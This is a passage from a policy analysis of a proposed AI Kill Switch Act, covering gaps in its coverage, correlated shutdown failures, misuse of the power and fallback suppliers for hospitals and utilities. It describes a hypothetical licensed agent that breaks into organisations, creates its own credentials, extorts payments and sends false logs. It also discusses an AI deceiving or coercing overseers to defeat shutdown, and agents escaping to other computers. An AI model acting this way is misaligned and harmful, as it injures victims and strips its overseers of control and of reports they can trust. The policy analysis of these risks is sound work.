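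In one illustration, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased computers. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new login credentials for itself, demands payments it calls consulting fees, and sends the firm false logs. The developer can't stop the agent because the licence gives it no control over the firm's copy.

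The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover this agent either. The firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the model, so DHS could not give it an order under the bill's initial definitions. The developer would be large enough to receive an order, but it cannot disable the firm's copy. DHS could extend its definitions to smaller firms in advance, or Congress could require developers to keep a means of disabling the copies they license, though that would give every licensee a new point of failure.

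Several steps toward shutting down an AI system can fail together. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to, the system's monitoring may be compromised, and officials may not agree in time that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable AI could try to cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. Multiplying the four probabilities would then badly underestimate the danger, because that calculation treats the failures as independent. The same error arises when a backup controller shares a power supply with the main one. Colgan and colleagues do not estimate how likely a joint failure is, and parts of their scenario assume more skill at deception than an ordinary fault would involve.

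### Misuse and mistaken orders

A power to shut down a rogue AI quickly can also be used quickly against a company that officials dislike. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly states who would order a shutdown, but is much less clear about what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

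An official could use a minor incident as a pretext to punish a critic of the government or to help a competitor. The duty to consult offers limited protection, since the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence serve the same president as the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill also exempts companies' non-public reports from disclosure laws, which protects trade secrets and security details but would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an official had an honest reason for an order. Congress and the appeals court would be the main checks, and both would act after the shutdown.

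Honest mistakes may be more common. One of the bill's triggers is concealment of an "intention", which officials can't observe. An agent that gives a false account of its work may be hiding something or may have made an error, and the two can look the same in the logs. The bill's audit would not help to tell them apart, because it checks whether the company obeyed. An independent technical review of the incident, within a day or two of the order, would be more useful.

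Public pressure could make officials too quick to order a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll, taken after a series of rogue AI incidents in the summer of 2026, in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. An official who left a dangerous model running would face severe blame, while the harm from an unnecessary shutdown would be spread over thousands of users. But fear of being blamed for a false alarm could also make officials hesitate.

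An attacker who could forge a shutdown order or break into the shutdown mechanism could cut off every user at once. Companies would therefore have to verify an order before obeying it, using a channel that still works when their ordinary systems are compromised. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes that developers may find a kill switch hard to build.

### The supporters' reply

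Supporters answer that these systems already cause harm and that companies' promises are not enough. Lieu said in August that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a commonsense way to keep humans in control (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

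Supporters of a shutdown law can also point out that the government already stops AI models, using tools that Congress designed for other purposes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued export controls in June that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. If officials will intervene in an emergency anyway, a law that requires a proportionate response, notice to users and access to the courts may be safer than leaving officials to improvise.

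This is a good argument for having a law and for making companies prove that they can stop their own models, but a weaker one for this bill's emergency power as written. The bill would work best against a large company's model running on computers the company controls. The company can usually stop such a model itself, so the order adds most when the company refuses or delays. For an agent that has escaped to other computers, the bill adds little beyond the duty to report.

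### Notice and substitutes for dependent users

The bill covers only companies whose models bring in at least $500 million a year, so a full shutdown would affect many users at once. Some would only be inconvenienced, but others might lose software that summarises patient records, answers emergency enquiries or schedules repairs to power lines. The bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but not when it issues emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to the incident. The bill also gives hospitals no express right to appeal against an order that cuts off their supplier.

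A contract with a second supplier helps a hospital that loses access to its AI model, but may fail if all the model's users lose access at once. Suppose one model handles 60% of an industry's AI work and its competitors handle the other 40%. If the competitors can raise their output by 30%, they can take on 0.3 × 40 = 12 percentage points of the displaced work, or a fifth of it. The other four-fifths would have no supplier. Hospitals and utilities would need a supplier to have reserved capacity for them, or a regulator would have to decide in advance whose requests come first.

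An earlier version of the same model could be a better substitute, because it can run on the computers freed by suspending the current one. The bill would require DHS to consider mandating this option, but does not make it compulsory. The option suits faults introduced by an update, but would be unsafe if both versions shared the fault or if an attacker controlled the company's servers. For the most critical users, the supplier could keep an older version on separate computers, with no power to take actions and no connection to the suspended system.

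The right amount of notice depends on how long users need to take over from the AI. If the hypothetical water plant used a hosted model to set its chemical dose, an hour's notice would let its staff switch over calmly. Without notice, even the prompt handover in the earlier example would leave them only five minutes to spare. Knight Capital's experience suggests that an email to head office at two in the morning would be missed, so the notice should reach the control room as an automatic alarm.

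But advance notice also gives an escaped agent or an attacker time to react. If the incident allowed, DHS could slow the model for most users and give critical users an hour to stop using it. Otherwise, the order would have to take effect immediately, and users would be protected only if they had prepared. The regulations could require suppliers to hold unannounced shutdown drills with their hospital and utility customers, starting with shutdowns of a few minutes at quiet times. A customer that failed a drill would need a better fallback before it relied on the model for anything urgent.
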